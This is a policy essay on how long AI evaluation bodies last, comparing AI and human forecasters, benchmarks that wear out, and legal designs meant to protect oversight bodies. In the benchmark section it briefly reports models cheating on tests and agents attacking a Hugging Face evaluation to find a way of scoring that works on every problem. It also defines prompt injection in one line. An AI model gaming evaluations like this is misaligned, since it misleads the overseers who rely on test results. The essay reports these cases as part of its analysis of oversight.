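Metaculus, a forecasting website founded in 2015, is a public benefit corporation that sells forecasting tournaments, private versions of its site and the services of its best forecasters. It has also relied on grants, including $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Since 2024 it has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with AI bots that outside developers enter for prizes. Metaculus' *FutureEval* puts the prizes at $175,000 a year.

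In each season, the professionals answer about a hundred of the questions that the bots answer, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. It picks the ten bots that did best on the other questions and combines their forecasts, using the median for questions with a yes or no answer. It combines the professionals' forecasts in the same way. The bots' score on a question is then

100 × ln(*b* / *p*)

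where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *p* is the probability that the professionals gave it. Suppose the professionals put the chance of an event at 80 percent and the bots put it at 70. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 / 0.8), or about −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3 / 0.2), or about +41, because they had left more room for the surprise.

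A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table gives the average score for each season. The third column converts that average into the probability the bots would typically have given the true outcome when the professionals gave it 50 percent.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when professionals gave 50% | Professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% | Yes |
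| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% | No |

The bots were further behind in mid-2025 than a year earlier, then almost closed the gap within a year. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates that if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer 2026 gap would appear more than 90% of the time.

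That does not prove the bots and the professionals are equal, because a hundred questions could not rule out a small lead for either side. In its spring analysis, Metaculus gave a range of −4.87 to 2.37 for the true gap. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the spring questions, but the bots won by more when they won. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the bots match the professionals only after someone has identified the good ones.

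The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, reached a similar result with its own test, ForecastBench. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with human superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters for the first time on questions from prediction markets, which usually need more judgment than questions about data series.

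The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It has since estimated statistically how they would have done on newer questions. It admits that this estimate gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment criticized the comparison and said that AI had not equaled its forecasters in its client work, though the sample was small. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also cited Metaculus's statements that the professionals led "by a large margin", but results from the 2026 seasons have made those statements out of date.

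de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, has an interest on the other side, because he works with an AI forecasting company. But he had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, and he changed his mind in August, when bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest open to everyone. AI systems finished first and second the following month, AFP reported in October.

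Metaculus and the institute are safer than a firm that sells only human forecasts, because someone has to compare the accuracy of AI forecasters. But for each comparison they must pay professionals to research a hundred questions, and the results are out of date within months. Funders may also ask why they should pay ten people to match what a program can produce for a few dollars. Companies dropped their internal prediction markets when managers did not use the forecasts, and cheaper forecasts would not have changed that.

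Some questions would still be worth asking people. The institute runs a panel of several hundred experts who regularly answer questions about the future of AI. A government can't find out from a bot what AI researchers expect, how much experts disagree, or whether they will accept a policy based on the answer. Such a panel has legitimacy that a more accurate program would lack, but its accuracy is doubtful. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave an AI system about a 2 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

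### Tests that wear out

AI evaluators' tests also go out of date quickly, a problem the older bodies hardly had. A test of AI ability can stop being informative within a year, because once every strong model gets nearly full marks, it no longer shows which one is stronger. A back-pain guideline may take several years to go out of date, and pollsters can ask the same question about the president for eight decades.

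In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People could solve all of them, but the best AI models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, the foundation verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

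Humanity's Last Exam stayed difficult for longer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gathered its 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in many subjects. When Phan and colleagues released it in January 2025, none of the models they tested reached 10 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools such as web search. Tools help, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but scores have clearly risen.

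Mistakes in the answer key make high scores hard to interpret. If 10 percent of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90 percent, and one that scores higher may have memorized the errors. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse estimated that about 29 percent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions.

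Models can also score well on a test without having the ability it measures. Some have seen the questions in their training data, and others cheat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took only four hours to find a method that worked on every problem. The test's builders had estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its targets could not be broken in the intended way, and an agent given an impossible task has a strong reason to look for another way to score.

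When a test wears out, a small body has to replace it and pay most of the cost again. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, or about $200 a question, not counting staff time. That would be $100,000 a year if the test lasted five years, but $750,000 a year if it lasted eight months, as ARC-AGI-3 nearly did. The replacement usually costs more, because it has to be harder and fewer people can write it.

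METR's best-known measure has the same difficulty. It estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every seven months for six years. To find an agent's limit, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, so the tasks must lengthen at the same pace, by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If METR pays a skilled person $100 to do a one-hour task for comparison, the equivalent task two years later takes nearly eleven hours and costs almost $1,100. METR can save money by estimating some of the times, but the estimates are less reliable. The title of one study listed on METR's website says that AI capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

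Besides the expense, replacing a test means that last year's scores can't be compared with this year's, much as the end of Gallup's approval rating broke the comparison between presidents. Readers have to learn to trust the new test when they had only just come to trust the old one. Staff also spend time writing questions that they could spend investigating incidents. AI companies have the most money for new tests, so an evaluator that needs a new one every year will find it harder to refuse their help.

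Forecasting tests stay useful longer in one respect, because nobody can train a model on the answers to next season's questions, and news events provide new questions for free. But the human forecasts used for comparison don't carry over to new questions, so Metaculus has to pay its professional forecasters again every season.

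## Design choices that make a body harder to remove, and their costs

The rules a body works under can make it harder to close, silence or ignore, but they can't keep its tests from wearing out. Four bodies have survived a sponsor cutting them off or leaving, each with a different kind of protection.

### Four bodies that lasted or came back

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which Congress created in 1964, studies how federal agencies make rules and settle disputes, and recommends improvements. It has up to 101 members, most of them senior agency officials and the rest mainly lawyers and professors, and nobody has to follow their recommendations. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, although it cost less than $2 million a year. In 2004 Supreme Court Justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, who often disagreed on cases, appeared together before a House subcommittee to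 praise its work. Congress funded it again in 2009, and it had a chairman again in 2010.

The statutes of the Administrative Conference of the United States and the Office of Technology Assessment both stayed in force after the bodies closed, but only the conference reopened. It was cheaper, had offended neither party, and had admirers whom both parties respected. Because its statute was still in force, those admirers needed only a small item in a spending bill to revive it, though getting one took them fourteen years.

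Denmark's parliament set up its Board of Technology in the mid-1980s and made it permanent by law in 1995. The board became known for consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts in public and then wrote a joint report. In late 2011 a new government dropped the board's grant from the next year's budget, and parliament repealed the law. The board continued as a private foundation funded by project money, much of it from European Union research programs. It kept its methods and much of its reputation, but it lost its official role as parliament's adviser and now has to work largely on subjects that funders will pay for.

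A Labor government created Australia's Climate Commission in 2011, without a statute, to explain climate science to the public. The scientist Tim Flannery led it. Tony Abbott's conservative government took office on September 18, 2013, and closed the commission the next day. Within a week, Flannery and his colleagues had reopened it as a charity, the Climate Council, and raised about A$1 million, mostly in small donations.

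Two United Nations agencies founded the IPCC, the climate panel, in 1988. It has 195 member governments, so no single one can end it. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw, and the panel went on with its next assessment. Member governments also find the panel's conclusions hard to disown, because they approve the short summary of each report line by line and by consensus. The scientists who wrote the report attend these sessions and can reject wording that contradicts it.

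### A statute

Abbott also wanted to abolish Australia's Climate Change Authority, which advises on emissions targets. The commission had been abolished in a day, but Parliament had created the authority by an act in 2011, so abolishing it took another act, which the Senate would not pass. The authority survived but lost most of its staff, and ministers largely ignored its advice until Labor returned to power in 2022 and gave it more money and a formal role in setting targets. This agrees with the American finding that agencies with a statute are much less likely to end in a given year, but it also suggests that a statute protects little beyond an agency's existence.

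A statute makes a pointless body just as hard to remove as a useful one. In 1897 Congress set up a Board of Tea Experts, a handful of tasters who met each year to decide which teas were good enough to import. Nixon tried to abolish it in 1970, but it lasted until 1996.

A majority that badly wants a body gone can repeal its law, as Denmark's did. The US Congress came close to doing the same to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created the board in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and elsewhere. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and handed its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors who advise the board reminded lawmakers in a letter (MIAG, 2025) that past scandals had driven investors away and prompted Congress to create the board.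 The Senate dropped the provision, mainly because its rules keep such matters out of budget bills. The next year the board was revising its quality-control rules for auditors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*.

### A duty to publish

The PCAOB has a second protection, a legal duty to publish a report on every inspection. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the number of reports at more than 150 a year and calls the duty unique among American regulators that carry out inspections. Because of this duty, officials could not quietly tell the PCAOB to pause its reports, as they reportedly told CAISSI to do.

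A hostile sponsor can still influence the content of the reports. The same article raises the question of whether the SEC, which appoints the board, or the board's new members might be diluting the findings on the largest firms. As a concession to the firms, Congress also required the board in 2002 to keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

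Publication would have greater drawbacks for AI tests. A full account of how a model helped a novice toward a weapon would also help other novices, and a company that expects publication may share less with its testers.

### Several sponsors

Because 195 governments must approve each line, the IPCC's summaries can be bland. In 2014 the Harvard economist Robert Stavins, a lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut about three quarters of that part of the summary before they would accept it. The full report kept the material, but few ministers read full reports. The process is also slow, and the last complete round of assessments took from 2015 to 2023.

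Having many sponsors does not stop one powerful sponsor from changing a body's leadership. In 2002 the Bush administration declined to renominate Robert Watson, the American chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whom ExxonMobil had lobbied to have replaced. The United States backed an Indian candidate, Rajendra Pachauri, who won the vote. The IPCC's conclusions about warming did not soften afterwards, so in this case the change mattered less than its opponents had feared.

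A body can also protect itself by relying on many small donors. No single donor can defund the Climate Council, because none gives much of its money. But people donate to it because they already agree with it, and a minister can dismiss its reports as campaigning more easily than he could dismiss an official commission's.

### A board that both parties share

The Office of Technology Assessment had such a board, and in 1995 the House leadership left half the seats empty. A shared board is also prone to deadlock. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, has six seats. No more than three can go to one party, and most decisions need four votes. The commission has repeatedly split three to three on whether to investigate a complaint, and when fewer than four seats are filled, it can't make those decisions at all.

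Legal protection for such boards has also weakened in the United States. Until recently, a president could dismiss members of many independent commissions only for misconduct or neglect. Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing either reason, and her case reached the Supreme Court. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) counts the Court's decision among those that have reduced agencies' independence. Lewis found that American agencies with fixed terms and party balance lasted longer, but he studied agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and a new one could not count on the same protection.

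### A decision that needs the finding

The strongest protection in the earlier cases is that others depend on the body's judgments. Congress can't easily do without the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates, and drug companies want NICE's approval. The danger is that users will keep relying on a body after its judgments have become unreliable.

Credit rating agencies are the clearest example of bodies protected by regulation. From 1975, American regulators wrote the ratings of a few approved agencies into their own rules, such as those on how much capital a broker had to hold. Investors then needed the ratings whether or not they were accurate. The agencies gave top ratings to thousands of mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008, yet all the large agencies stayed in business. In 2010, Congress told regulators to remove the references to ratings.

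Binding findings also give a sponsor more reason to capture the body, as Kennedy did with the vaccine committee.

### A home outside the sponsor's control

JASON, a group of academic scientists who have advised the US government on defense since about 1960, chooses its own members and works through a private contractor. In 2002 DARPA ended its contract after JASON refused to admit members whom the agency had picked, and another Pentagon office took the group on. When the Pentagon dropped it in 2019, the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons hired it. JASON survived the loss of both sponsors because its members had university jobs and more than one agency wanted their advice.

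The main drawback of housing a body outside government is limited access. A foundation or contractor sees secret information only when someone lets it, and officials can ignore its findings without explaining why. An outside host can also be as difficult as a government, as Oxford was for the Future of Humanity Institute.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development center for the Commerce Department as a compromise. Private organizations run such centers, including several of the national laboratories, under long contracts with agencies. The center could pay more than the civil service and compete with AI companies for staff. It would still have one main customer, which could decline to renew the contract.

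### The bill to write CAISSI into law

The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on June 25, 2026. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which is the bill's main text, directs the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days. It does not mention the center NIST already has. Everyone involved assumes the two centers are the same, but the secretary could set up a new one with different people.

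The secretary appoints the director, who must be qualified for the job. The bill sets no term and no limit on dismissal, so the White House could legally push out another director after four days, as it did Collin Burns.

Under the bill, Congress would still decide each year how much of the authorized $20 million to provide. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million and then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a procedural rule that bars bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The bill also limits the center to fifteen specially paid technical experts, and Obernolte withdrew his attempt to lift that limit too.

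**Publication.** The director "may" publish an evaluation but does not have to. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft from six days earlier, required the center to publish its standards and guidelines, but the later text drops that requirement. Nothing that a company shares with the center may become public without the company's consent. Since the center needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model, the consent rule could let the company block much of a report.

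**Access to decisions.** The bill requires the White House to include the director in any interagency process it runs on AI policy, and lets the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This clause addresses the center's lack of influence better than anything else in the bill, but it does not oblige anyone to listen to the director.

The bill would protect the center from abolition by order, but it would do little to prevent defunding, a change of leadership or silence. It would also bar any government from using information a company shares to regulate that company's related activities. That would make companies more willing to cooperate, but it would rule out the arrangement that has protected NICE, in which a finding leads to a decision.

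Each year the secretary would have to report to two committees on the center's budget and goals and on dangerous new abilities in AI models, which would tell Congress a little more than it learns now. A stronger version could add a deadline. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* praises a separate bill to protect AI whistleblowers, under which a worker may go to federal court if the Labor Department has not ruled within 180 days. A similar rule could require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date unless the secretary gave Congress a signed, written reason for withholding it.

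According to the House Science Committee, the three additions it accepted to the bill concerned standards for AI agents, research on how models reach their answers, and AI systems that do AI research. The bill has not moved since June. The American Institute of Physics's tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists nothing after the committee vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

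They may then ask for more. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have talked about moving the center to the Energy, War or State Department because Commerce exists to promote business. The bill only permits the secretary to study a move out of NIST.

### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists starts from a different weakness, the evaluator's dependence on the company it judges. Its September memo says that AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This is overstated, because Britain's institute tests models without payment from their makers, but companies do decide which evaluators get access.

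The memo proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. An auditor would then have no reason to please a company in the hope of being hired again.

The best evidence for assigning auditors in this way comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. It covered 473 factories that had to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution. Ordinary auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit, whatever the true level. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In that group, false reports that a factory was within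 the limit fell by 80 percent, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of dust in a chimney than one of the risk that a model will help with an attack. Still, the experiment is unusually good evidence that who picks and pays the auditor changes what the auditor reports.

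In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Al Franken's amendment to have a board assign credit rating agencies to new securities. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never adopted the plan. The agencies had opposed it, and some AI auditors who already have good clients would oppose a similar one.

The opt-in fee is the proposal's weak point. The PCAOB has a reliable income because public companies and brokers must pay its fees. If joining is voluntary, the companies that most need a strict auditor have the most reason to stay out, and a member that dislikes its auditor can leave. Congress could give companies a reason to join, for instance by requiring membership for those that sell AI to the government.

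The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a president could probably replace its leaders. To limit this risk, the memo proposes that government supervise private auditors instead of doing the audits, so that a hostile administration has less to take over. Such an administration could still withdraw accreditation from an auditor it disliked.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* favors a pooled fund, run by an independent manager, that would pay only assessors that have good security and a record of finding flaws. Its precedent is the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and foundations paid for and the nonprofit Meridian Institute managed. The companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum, later took over the management, so an independent manager also needs protection against being replaced.

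### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares such auditors, who check whether a company follows its safety procedures and the law, to accounting firms.

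A legal duty on AI companies to have themselves audited protects the audits but not any particular auditor. If METR or Apollo closed, the companies would have to find another auditor. The duty also addresses two weaknesses of private evaluators, which are that companies can stop inviting them and that their income depends on donors. The audits would continue even if the legislature cut its own budget.

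The law does much less about pressure from the company under audit. If developers choose and pay their auditors, auditors in Illinois will be in the same position as the rating agencies before 2008 and Gujarat's ordinary auditors. The clearinghouse would fit well here because it would decide who does the audits the law requires. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

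A compliance audit also covers less than an evaluation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face surprised the people running the test, and a yearly check against written procedures might not have caught what METR's investigators found in six days of reading transcripts.

Congress may also override the law. Lawyers and journalists already disagree about whether the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would do so. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the act could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which mentions the Illinois bill, says such laws would stand. The draft would also have licensed private auditors and required the largest developers to have one, though they would not have had to follow the auditor's advice.

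In July Obernolte and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would replace differing state rules with a single national standard for independent audits. That could strengthen the Illinois idea or replace it with something weaker, depending on what the audits must cover.

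### The case for planned endings

All of these designs make sense only if the body should last. Some people who want strong oversight of AI doubt that it should, for good reasons.

AI changes faster than statutes. The House bill names seven kinds of attack for the center to study, including prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. That list may be outdated by 2031. Letting an office expire and designing a better one is easier than persuading Congress to reform an office that has staff, contractors and friendly committee members. The tea tasters survived for 99 years partly because hardly anyone outside the trade cared enough to abolish them.

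Temporary bodies can also be blunter, because their members don't have to worry about renewal or later budget cuts. Congress created the commission on the September 11 attacks in November 2002, with five members chosen by each party's leaders. The commission reported in July 2004 and closed the next month. That December, Congress reorganized the intelligence agencies largely as the commission had recommended. But the commission was investigating one event. AI testers have to start again with every new model, and what they learned from the last one is useful only if some of them are still there.

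A sunset clause is meant to combine the two, since lawmakers can renew the body when its time runs out. The House bill sets one at five years, whereas Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) had called for permanent authorization. Under a permanent statute, the center's opponents would need to get a law through both chambers and past the president to end it, but under a sunset clause its supporters would need to do so to keep it. The difference is large because Congress passes few laws. Renewal would also give companies and rival agencies a chance to demand changes.

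Past sunset clauses have had little effect in either direction. They did not shorten the lives of the New Deal bodies that had them. About three dozen American states passed general sunset laws after Colorado did so in 1976, but roughly a third of those had repealed or suspended them by 1990, largely because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. The clause would be milder for CAISSI than it looks because the center already exists without a statute. Expiry would return it to its present position, although companies would lose the bill's guarantee of confidentiality.

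Another option is to have several small bodies instead of one permanent office. Suppose the single office has a 3 percent chance of closing each year, and each of three small bodies has an 8 percent chance. The single office then has about a 74 percent chance of surviving ten years (0.97¹⁰). Each small body has only a 43 percent chance, but the chance that at least one survives is about 82 percent (1 − 0.57³). The 82 percent figure assumes that the bodies close for unrelated reasons. If one hostile government could close all three at once, the chance would fall back toward 43 percent. The small bodies should therefore have different sponsors, such as a federal agency, a state, a foundation and a foreign government.

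Asterisk's essay makes the political version of this argument. It proposes that technical experts work for Congress and state attorneys general as well as the president, so that one administration can't disable them all. It acknowledges that spreading authority would also slow a good administration, and that some states will experiment badly.

Overlap also lets companies shop for the gentlest tester, as issuers of mortgage securities shopped among rating agencies, and it lets the sponsor of any one small body call it a duplicate. A small foundation can't test for dangers that only people with security clearances understand, so at least one of the bodies has to be a government office with enough money to hire such people.

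For AI, the best arrangement is probably a law that permanently requires large developers to admit an approved tester and requires the tester to publish its findings. The testing organization would have to win the job again every few years. Federally funded research centers already work somewhat like this, since an agency can sign for no more than five years at a time and must review the need for the center before renewing. But the agency conducts that review itself, so if a tester's findings had embarrassed the agency, someone else, such as GAO or a committee of Congress, would need to check its reasons for refusing to renew.
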